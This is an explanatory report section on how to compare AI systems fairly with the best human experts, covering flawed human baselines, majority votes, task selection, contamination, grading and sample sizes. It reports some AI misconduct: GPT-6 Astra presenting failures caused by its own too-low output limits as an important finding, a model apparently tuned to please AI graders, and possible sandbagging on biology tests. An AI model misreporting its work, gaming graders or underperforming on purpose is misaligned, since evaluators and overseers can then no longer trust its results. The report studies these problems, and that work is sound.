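By the early 2020s, AI systems were beating the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English comprehension. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that the leading systems were ahead on six of the ten tests, by as much as 7.8 points, and then examined where the human scores had come from.

The systems answered every item, but on almost all the tasks people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 items, about 3 percent of the total. They scored 89 percent, and the best system scored 92.4 percent. A score of 89 percent on 100 items has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the system's 3.4-point lead may have come from which 100 items people answered.

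Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was unknown for one task. The lowest rate was for ReCoRD, a reading test on which the best system led by 4.7 points. Declerck and colleagues suggest low pay as one possible reason for the gap. The human scores were also calculated in different ways. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score of 80 percent is an average over individuals. On RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another, the human score of 93.6 percent comes from majority votes of five people.

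Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key lists as true the statement that washing your hair with shower gel is bad. A system trained on similar items can learn the habits of the people who wrote the key and get credit for an answer that a careful reader would reject.

Declerck and colleagues found no adequate basis for the claims of superhuman performance, or for the opposite claim that humans were still better. Those systems are long obsolete, so the audit doesn't show what current ones can do, but the faults in the human baselines were still common two years later. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) developed a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines and used it to review 115 of them.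 They judged that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between humans and AI. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, which Wei co-wrote, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) list some of the faults that the review documented, including small or convenience samples, different test items for humans and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

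### The luckiest expert and the majority vote

The faults in SuperGLUE mostly flattered the systems. Two common ways of calculating a baseline can flatter the humans instead.

Suppose twenty experts each answer 50 questions, and each expert has a 60 percent chance of getting any question right. The standard deviation of one person's score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 6.9 points. The highest of twenty scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer will get about 73 percent, of which 13 points are luck. If the testers take 73 percent as the level of the best human, a system that gets 68 percent of such questions right on average will seem worse than someone it would normally beat by 8 points. Recruiting more experts makes the problem worse. With a hundred of them, the top score would be about 77 percent.

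The remedy is to retest the top scorers on fresh questions and ignore their first scores. In this example, they would all fall back to about 60 percent. Real experts differ in skill. If their true skill varied with a standard deviation of 7 points, about as much as luck does here, the top scorer would get roughly 78 percent the first time and 69 percent on the retest. But the most skilled of the twenty would have a true level of about 73 percent and might not have come first, so it is better to retest the top five or so, and to use many more questions. With 500 questions, luck moves each score by only about 2 points.

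Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as their baseline and did not retest, so the baseline probably includes some luck in the humans' favor. By their measure, Claude Opus 5.5 still used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Any luck in the baseline makes that lead more convincing. But 24 experts for eight tasks is about three per task, and the best of three may not be near the top of the field. The confidence interval reflects variation between tasks and between runs, but not the chance that other experts would have done better. The result is good evidence that the model outperforms strong practitioners at designing such experiments, but weaker evidence that it outperforms the best.

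Majority voting raises human scores in another way. Suppose that five people answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five people each answer 80 percent of questions correctly and make their errors independently, their majority vote will be correct about 94 percent of the time. A system that scores 90 percent would beat each of them but lose to their vote, so a voted baseline doesn't measure any one person's level. Voting could therefore explain the gap between SuperGLUE's human scores of 80 percent on WiC and 93.6 percent on RTE, even if people don't find WiC much harder.

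Voting helps only if the experts make different mistakes. It doesn't help when an ambiguous sentence misleads all five experts. If each expert scores 80 percent and they always make the same mistakes, their vote also scores 80 percent. A voted score is a legitimate measure of what a panel can do, but the testers should label it as a panel's score and let the system vote over several attempts too.

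### One expert, a team or an expert with AI

Most people would take "better than the best human experts" to mean better than any one of them working alone. Chess and Go programs established their superiority by beating individual champions, and individuals are also the easiest to identify, pay and retest. But teams do much expert work, such as surgery and running drug trials. A system could beat each member of a surgical team at that person's own tasks and still coordinate an operation worse than the team does.

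A contest that Epoch AI, a research group, held at MIT in 2025 shows how much the choice matters. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, which had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 questions from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, according to its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* OpenAI's o4-mini, then the strongest system on the benchmark, did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined. The combined score, which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives as 35 percent, counts every question that at least one team solved. Forty people working together might have scored higher or lower. Because the score combines eight separate attempts, a fair comparison would give the model eight attempts too.

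A team is not always much stronger than its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) cites studies in organizational psychology in which human teams matched their best member once they knew who that was. A team may therefore add little to an outstanding individual on questions within one specialty, though its advantage should be larger when the work crosses specialties. In the paper's own experiments, teams of language models did substantially worse than their best member, even after the researchers told them which member was the expert. So testers shouldn't assume that a fair comparison with a human team requires a system with several agents.

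The third possible rival is an expert who uses AI. Such an expert can do worse than the AI alone, because people often override good answers that they could have handed in unchanged. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the result depended heavily on which side was stronger. The combination beat the better side by 0.46 standard deviations where the humans were stronger, but did worse than the better side by 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

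Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and summarize 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments test the AI by itself. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average is a good prediction for a particular profession.

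These averages may also understate what a practiced expert can do with a familiar tool. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 studies behind the 2024 results and found that most gave participants nothing to help them learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence that humans and AI did better together in studies with feedback, especially when the AI also explained its answers. An expert who has used a model every day for a year has had a lot of feedback. In chess, teams of humans and machines stayed ahead of machines alone for a time, as a later section describes.

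*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model can build AI agents for a business, let its human participants use Claude Code, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, and on most tasks the better of them beat the average of three successful attempts by an agent running the same model. This is weak evidence that people still add something, because choosing the better of two people again rewards luck. If individual people and the agent had identical ability and equally variable scores, the better of two people would still come out ahead on about 70 percent of tasks. Counting only the agent's successful attempts, however, favors the agent. *AppSci-Bench* concludes that neither side is consistently ahead.

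The choice of human comparison can change the verdict. Suppose that a system scores 80, the best individual scores 72 on a retest and 84 when using the system, and a team of specialists scores 78. If the required margin is 5 points and the scores are exact, the system outperforms the best individual, does not lead the team by enough, and still benefits from the expert's help. A developer could publish the first result and a professional association the third, and both would be telling the truth.

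Claims about the best human experts should by default compare the AI system with an unaided individual, because most readers will assume that comparison, or with a team in professions that normally work in teams. Evaluations should report results for experts using AI separately and give the name and version of the AI they used. If the experts use last year's model and the system under test is this year's, the result mixes the experts' contribution with the progress between the two models.

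### When the best are too few or too expensive

Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of $9,123 on each human attempt, including pay of $119 an hour. They spent an average of $282 on each attempt by Opus 5.5. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the human baseline for eight tasks cost about $219,000. World-leading specialists would cost more, and some would refuse regardless of the pay.

Testers can save money by first comparing the system with ordinary specialists, who are easier to find than leading experts. If the system loses to them, the claim has failed and there is no need to hire anyone better. Leading experts are then needed only for the task families in which the system clearly beats the ordinary specialists. If the leading experts will not take part, the testers should narrow the claim to the people they did test, for example "better than the nine specialists who took part".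 METR sometimes uses an expert's estimate of how long a task would take instead of a measured time. This is reasonable for roughly sorting tasks by length, but an estimate cannot show that a system beats the expert who made it.

Another approach is to estimate how human groups would do from their scores on other tests. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the Rosetta Stone framework, which places AI models and benchmarks on a common scale. As Epoch AI explains, each model has one number for its capability, much like a chess rating, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

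expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is 2 units above the difficulty should score about 88 percent. The framework can therefore compare two models that have never taken the same test. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups to the scale by treating each group as another model.

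| Human group | Estimated capability | Examples of the scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Online workers on general-knowledge and school science questions |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | People with doctorates in other subjects on GPQA Diamond |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | PhD-level specialists on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | The combined FrontierMath teams; the level of agreement among finance experts |
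| Top performer | 4.53 | The top player on GeoBench, a test of guessing locations; one mathematics olympiad gold medalist |

GPT-5, the strongest model in that analysis, was at 2.81, between the domain expert and the committee. The lab extended the trend and projected that AI would reach the level of the top performers around October 2027, with a 95 percent interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The interval leaves out uncertainty about how good the top performers are, which is the weakest part of the estimate. Their position depends on two scores of 90 percent, one from a geography game. The S-curve is nearly flat at that height, so small differences in score correspond to large differences in estimated capability. With a slope of 1, a score of 95 percent instead of 90 would raise the estimate from that test by about 0.75, more than the gap between a domain expert and a committee. The committee's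 position is not much more reliable, because agreement among finance experts is not a test score.

The scale also assumes that tasks which are hard for AI are hard for people. The lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people and hard for models. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The lab acknowledges these limits, and also that most groups had only two to four scores, from studies with different pay, time limits and tools.

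Romero and colleagues propose a scale based on the share of the world's population that could do a task. If the share is p, the level is −log(p) to a chosen base, so in base 10 a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3. They start from the results of school and reasoning tests and have a language model estimate how the rest of the world would do. This is a sensible way to measure how far a system exceeds ordinary people. But the leading specialists in a field may be one person in ten million, which would be level 7, and a sample of schoolchildren contains almost no information about them. Such scales cannot replace a direct contest with the best experts, but they can help testers decide where one is worth holding.

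## Choosing the tasks and grading work that may exceed the graders

Even a comparison with the right experts can mislead if its tasks don't test the ability in question. Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly and so have to show that a questionnaire captures it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that AI testing has the same problem. Users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark.

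A benchmark score can misrepresent a model's ability in several ways. GSM8K, a benchmark of short word problems in school mathematics, is supposed to measure multi-step reasoning, but the grader checks only whether the final answer matches the key. A model can therefore get full marks by recalling a similar problem, or lose marks by writing the right number in the wrong format.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Although 78 percent of the papers defined the ability they tested, the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53 percent of the papers, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. 32 percent compared results with a human baseline, and 16 percent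 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The source of the tasks also affects what a score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. The review's own percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was about 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, though people still cite many of them.

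Psychologists often check a test by its correlations. A mathematics score should correlate more strongly with other mathematics scores than with scores for something else. This check is less informative for language models, because larger models tend to do better at everything. Kearns found that when researchers extract a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, the "abilities" are often little more than a measure of the model's size. Kearns's own method, which accounts for size separately, better predicted scores on benchmarks it had not used. For a claim about a profession, it is more useful to ask practitioners what the tasks leave out, and to check whether people who score well are also good at the job.

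### Contamination, faulty keys and ceilings

Contamination can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a system can solve 60 percent of a certain kind of problem and an expert can solve 65 percent. If 20 of the 100 problems in a test were in the system's training data and it has memorized their answers, it will score about 68 percent and appear better than the expert. The risk is greater when testers reuse old material, and 38 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed took items from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

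The simplest protection is to keep the test questions unpublished. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations, publishes its grading standards but not its questions. It aims to keep 65 percent of the questions from each round to the next, so that results stay comparable, and replaces the rest. But when a private test is run on a model that its developer hosts, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and readers have to trust the developer not to keep them.

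Testers can also write new tasks after the model's training has ended, or seal the answers before the test by depositing them with a third party or publishing them in encrypted form. First Proof, which the section on mathematics covers, used research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Experts may also have seen a problem before, so testers should ask them.

Fresh tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the system's score is hard to interpret unless people attempt both sets. Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on Slay the Spire, a video game that is almost ten years old and that models know a lot about, and on its sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Astra won 17 percent of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35 percent at the sequel's, which is easier. Top human players do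 far better, winning an estimated 85 percent and 95 percent. Their odds of winning are about 3.4 times as high in the sequel as in the original, and Astra's are about 2.6 times as high. Astra therefore does only slightly worse relative to people in the game it knows less about, so prior knowledge probably explains little of its score.

Faulty answer keys are common. Epoch AI has begun auditing benchmarks (Stewart 2026). In the batch that Mantell and Stewart describe, it verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that SemiAnalysis, the firm behind GDPx, flagged nearly half the tasks in a popular coding benchmark as broken. SemiAnalysis has a competing benchmark to promote, but its figure is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's results.

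If 10 of the 200 answers in a key are wrong, an expert who is always right scores 95 percent. A system can score higher only by reproducing some of the errors. Independent specialists should therefore re-examine every question on which a strong human or the system disagrees with the key, without knowing who gave which answer. If they re-examine only the questions the system was marked wrong on, they will correct only the errors that lowered the system's score, which will tilt the result in its favor.

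Even with a perfect answer key, a test has a ceiling, the highest score it allows. OpenAI notes in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model's scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (98 percent), on ARC-AGI-3 and on ExploitBench have reached the limit of what those tests can measure. If a claim to outperform experts requires a lead of 5 points and the best expert scores 97 percent, no system can meet it. Tests also have a floor, the lowest score they allow. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a test in which nine models controlled a simulated robot. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse, and none put any laundry into a washing machine, so neither task helps to rank them. The most useful tasks for comparing a system with the best experts are ones on which those experts do fairly well but clearly fall short of full marks.

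### Tasks selected by who solved them

The way testers find their tasks can decide whether the experts or the AI system wins. Suppose a field has 1,000 problems, and a group of experts and an AI system are equally good, each able to solve 600. Both can solve 400, only the experts can solve another 200, only the system can solve a different 200, and neither can solve the last 200. An earlier version of the system could solve 450, including 300 that the experts can also solve and 150 that they cannot.

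| How the testers choose the tasks | Tasks available | Experts' score | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole field | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Problems that the experts have solved | 600 | 100% | 67% |
| Open problems, which the experts have failed to solve | 400 | 0% | 50% |
| Problems that the earlier version failed | 550 | 55% | 27% |
| Problems that the system has already solved | 600 | 67% | 100% |

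Each side's ability is the same in every row. People who want to show that AI is far behind can cite the second or fourth row, and a developer can cite the third or fifth, all without falsifying anything.

Most tests of professional work resemble the second row, because a person has usually completed any task that has a known good answer. Examples include exam questions, repaired software bugs and the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the system's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the system passes if its work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8 percent.

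Human level on this index is about 50 percent, not 100, because a second professional exactly as good as the first would do better work about half the time. The figure would be somewhat higher if there were many ties. Fable 5 was still well below parity, but a future system at 60 percent might be ahead of the professionals while seeming to fail on two projects in five. Giving the same projects to a second group of professionals would show what score counts as parity.

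The fourth row describes benchmarks that researchers keep hard by discarding tasks that current models can do. This keeps the benchmarks useful for tracking progress, but it also guarantees that the remaining tasks suit people better than they suit AI.

A neutral sample starts from work as it arrives, before anyone has attempted it. Testers of a scan-reading system could take every scan that ten hospitals received in March and draw 300 at random within each task family, keeping both the routine scans and the ones that baffled everybody. The system and the experts would then read the scans for the first time, and the radiologist who originally read a scan would not take part. Few benchmarks come close to this. Of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17 percent used any random sampling.

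Testers also need a complete list of tasks to draw from. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* describes TaskNet, a project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and produced 202 task descriptions. Of these, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET, the database GDPval relied on. TaskNet's lists covered 89 percent of the tasks that other workers reported, compared with 79 percent for O*NET's. If the missing fifth consists largely of tasks like calming an angry client, a sample from O*NET will favor AI.

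Testers with a limited budget may drop the tasks that both sides can solve, or the ones that neither can. This enlarges any lead, though it doesn't favor either side. If the system could solve 620 of the 1,000 problems and the experts 600, the system would lead by 2 percentage points. Dropping 400 problems that both can solve would raise that lead to 3.3 points. The margin required to claim that the system outperforms the experts has to allow for this increase.

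### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job. AI failed all the tasks he gave it, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI then expanded his experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports, which are among the few tests built on tasks that an organization does regularly.

Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch AI graded the results by hand, using a list of requirements for each task based on the standard it applies to its employees. A score of 100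 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, at 65 percent. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgment. Fable made a chart too crowded with information to communicate its point, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about those models' abilities.

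Hong and colleagues warn that 65 percent does not mean two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Every output would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it, and someone has to find the faults before fixing them.

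The next round tested six models, and Hong (2026) reported the results in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the contractor level at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

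The 17-point gap is surprising because, as Zvi also notes in *AI #195*, the two leading models are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. One likely reason is that a single number hides different strengths. Lee's earlier breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Being excellent at mathematics would raise a model's index without improving its charts much.

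The grading method may also have contributed. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, it would lose points when graded by hand. Nobody has tested this explanation against the first one.

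Chance may also account for part of the gap. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over the 11 tasks used in October would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anything from almost nothing to more than 30 points. Astra, which trailed in this comparison, was ahead in OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam and on the main GDPx leaderboard.

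These rounds are good evidence that late-2026 models cannot yet do Epoch AI's work unaided, but they have two limitations as evidence about the best experts. First, Epoch AI removes a task once a model reliably meets the standard on it, which partly guarantees the finding that no model reliably met the standard. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If that task had stayed in as a twelfth, with full marks, Fable's average would have been about 68 percent. Second, scores are capped at 100 percent, which means "good enough for Epoch AI to use", so a system that did the work ten times better than the staff would get the same score as one that just matched them.

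### When the graders are worse than the system

Epoch AI could grade its models because its staff knew what good work looked like. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that such grading stops working at about the level where a claim of superiority becomes interesting. Suppose researchers in 1970 had asked grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. For decades the grades would have ranked the programs correctly. By the late 1990s they would have begun to mislead, because the best move was no longer always the one a grandmaster would choose, and ten years later they would have been meaningless.

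To put numbers on Manheim's medical example, suppose that 1,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them have cancer, but the best radiologists can see only 80 of the tumors. Their verdicts become the answer key. A system that copies the radiologists scores 100 percent, while one that finds all 100 tumors scores 98 percent, because the key counts the 20 extra tumors as false alarms. Following up those 20 patients a year later could reveal the truth, but Manheim doubts that anybody would bother. The problem is worse for treatment, because if a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will reject the advice and nobody will learn that it was right.

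The argument has limits, some of which Manheim accepts. Recognizing good work is often easier than producing it. A grandmaster who would never have found a winning combination can follow it once it is on the board, and a mathematician can check a proof that would have taken someone else years to find. The problem is most serious when the advantage lies in judgments that nobody can break down into steps, and when the results come late or never. Testers have four main ways around it.

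Computers can check some answers directly. The program Lean, for example, can check every step of a formally written mathematical proof even if no human could have found the proof. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, and Lean does not assess whether a theorem is deep or dull. Similarly, software can pass every automatic test and still be impossible to maintain. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reliance on mechanical grading has biased benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. An AI system's lead on machine-checked tasks therefore supports a claim about those kinds of tasks but provides little evidence about the rest of the field.

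Real-world outcomes can be used to grade much more of a profession's work. If testers know which patients later developed cancer, they can grade readings of earlier scans without relying on radiologists' opinions. The drawbacks are delay and noise. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles and self-driving cars have half as many. Over 10 million miles, people would have about ten such crashes and the cars about five. Human drivers would have five or fewer about 7 percent of the time by luck alone, so even this much driving would not quite establish the cars' superiority at the usual 95 percent level. Outcomes also measure performance only under the conditions in which they were recorded. Manheim points out that self-driving cars obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds. And outcomes are available only for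 advice that somebody followed. To find out whether a system's unusual treatments work, a hospital would have to run a trial, which an ethics committee may reasonably refuse to approve if every expert thinks the treatment is dangerous.

A head-to-head contest needs no grader. Such contests work in chess, and they could work in trading or in attacking and defending computer networks. Once a system wins every game against people, further wins don't show how far ahead it is. Manheim says that a grandmaster playing a program could not necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly better. Chess players solved this by having programs play each other and calculating ratings from the results, a method that a later section explains. Most professional work, such as architecture, has no opponent. Testers can ask people to vote between two buildings, but then the voters are graders. Kearns cites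 evidence that companies distorted Chatbot Arena, a site that uses this kind of voting, by reporting their results selectively.

The remaining method is blind expert review, in which specialists compare pieces of work without knowing which came from a person. It can cover nearly any field, and it removes prejudice for or against AI as long as the style doesn't reveal the author. But Manheim's argument applies most to this method, and experts often disagree. Under30CEO reports that the experts who graded a core set of GDPval tasks agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and the graders' errors are independent, each grader is right about 82 percent of the time. A system whose work was better on 90 percent of tasks would then win only about 76 percent of comparisons. Random errors like these make a real lead look smaller. Adding graders can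 correct for them, but not for errors that all the graders share, such as overlooking the same tumor.

Clear written standards improve agreement between graders. Goldfarb and colleagues had experts judge AI answers about the news according to detailed rules, and agreement between the experts ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then adjusted an AI judge until its verdicts closely matched the experts', which makes large-scale grading affordable. But the judge also reproduces the experts' limits, because its developers treat every departure from the expert consensus as an error. Unadjusted AI judges don't solve this problem. In Goldfarb and colleagues' tests they agreed far less with the experts, and in Epoch AI's November round the models rated their own work above better work by people.

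Testers can measure how much to trust a panel by giving it old cases whose outcomes are known. If radiologists review scans from patients who developed cancer a year later and consistently mark down the reports that predicted it, their verdicts on a new system deserve little trust. If they can recognize the better report once they read its reasoning, blind review may be good enough. It is also sensible for testers to combine the methods, having a panel review all the work and following up the real outcomes for a random sample of cases, plus every case where the system and the panel disagreed.

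### What a failed test leaves open

A high score on clean tasks shows that a system has an ability, but a low score doesn't show that it lacks one, because the setup may have caused the failure. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new tools that let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10, with a median time of 4 minutes, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but someone who had seen only the first set would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

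Badly written instructions or an unfamiliar answer format can also make an AI system score below its ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required a structured format, which can itself be hard to follow. They recommend testing format-following separately and allowing retries, so that a misplaced bracket does not count as a failure of reasoning. Testers can also invite the developer to supply its best prompt and harness before the test, as long as the human experts get an equally good chance to prepare.

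More troubling, a model may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It can do this only if it can tell that it is being tested, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor. It also did slightly worse on some biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of OpenAI's safety report, Zvi says he is worried about sandbagging on those tests. The drop is small and has more ordinary explanations, so it is weak evidence of sandbagging. If a model does sandbag, though, better prompts will not fix its score, and testers may have to disguise the test as ordinary work or look for signs of holding back in the model's reasoning.

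How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A developer's claim that its system outperforms the best chemists fails if the system fails the agreed test, whatever the reason, and the developer can improve the setup and try again on fresh tasks. But a government that wants to know whether the same system could help someone make a chemical weapon should be much less reassured by the failed test.

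## How many trials, and how consistent the results must be

Suppose an AI system solves nine out of ten new problems and the best expert solves seven. Ten problems are too few to show that the system is better. Two contestants who would each solve 80 percent of such problems in the long run will finish at least two problems apart in about 39 percent of ten-problem tests.

A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of true success rates that a result leaves reasonably plausible. If a system solves nine problems out of ten, the exact interval is about 55 to 99.7 percent. The lower limit is 55 because a system with a lower true rate would solve nine or more out of ten less than about one time in forty. If the expert solves seven, the interval is about 35 to 93 percent, so the expert could easily be better than the system. Even a perfect score leaves a true rate of 69 percent plausible. Each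 round of First Proof has ten problems, so one round can separate only contestants whose true success rates are very far apart.

### How many tasks a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a lead that really exists. Testers usually aim for 80 percent. If the system and the expert attempt separate sets of tasks, each side needs about this many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

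p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the 95 percent confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. To distinguish a 90 percent success rate from an 85 percent one, each side needs 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 tasks. Because d is squared, detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many.

A claim that the system leads by at least a set margin needs more tasks, because the lower confidence limit has to be above the margin, not just above zero. In the formula, d becomes the true lead minus the margin. With a margin of 5 points, a system that is truly 6 points ahead therefore needs roughly 25 times as many tasks as one that is 10 points ahead. Testers will seldom be able to confirm a lead that barely exceeds the margin.

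Giving both sides the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't show who is better, so the result depends only on the tasks where they differ. Suppose the system alone solves 8 percent of the tasks and the expert alone solves 3 percent. The lead is still 5 points, but the variance in the formula falls from 0.2175 to 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05², or 0.1075, and about 340 tasks are enough. The reduction depends on both sides finding the same tasks hard. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on 22 percent of the tasks, and the test would still need 680.

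Jaffe and Sherburn spent $9,123 on each human attempt. At that rate, 340 attempts would cost $3.1 million for one task family. Most contests with leading experts will be much smaller and can confirm only large leads. Suppose that on 40 shared tasks the system alone solves ten and the expert alone solves two, which gives the system a 20-point lead. If the two were equally good, those twelve tasks would split at least that unevenly only 4 percent of the time. The system is therefore probably better, but its true lead could be smaller than 5 points.

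Tasks that share a source provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error of some Anthropic models' scores, which is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the true one. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The same problem arises with ten bugs from one codebase or ten scans from one patient. Testers should draw tasks from many sources and treat each source, rather than each task, as the independent unit.

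### Two kinds of chance

A score depends partly on which tasks the testers happened to draw and partly on how the system happened to perform on each. Repeating the attempts reduces only the second kind of chance. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average score over M tasks with N attempts at each:

variance = (τ² + w/N) / M

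τ² measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task, and w measures how much the outcome varies between attempts at the same task. With unlimited attempts w/N disappears, but τ²/M remains. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. An analyst who treats these as 400 independent results gets a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure is 7.3.

Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations were 40 to 60 percent too small. The true standard errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

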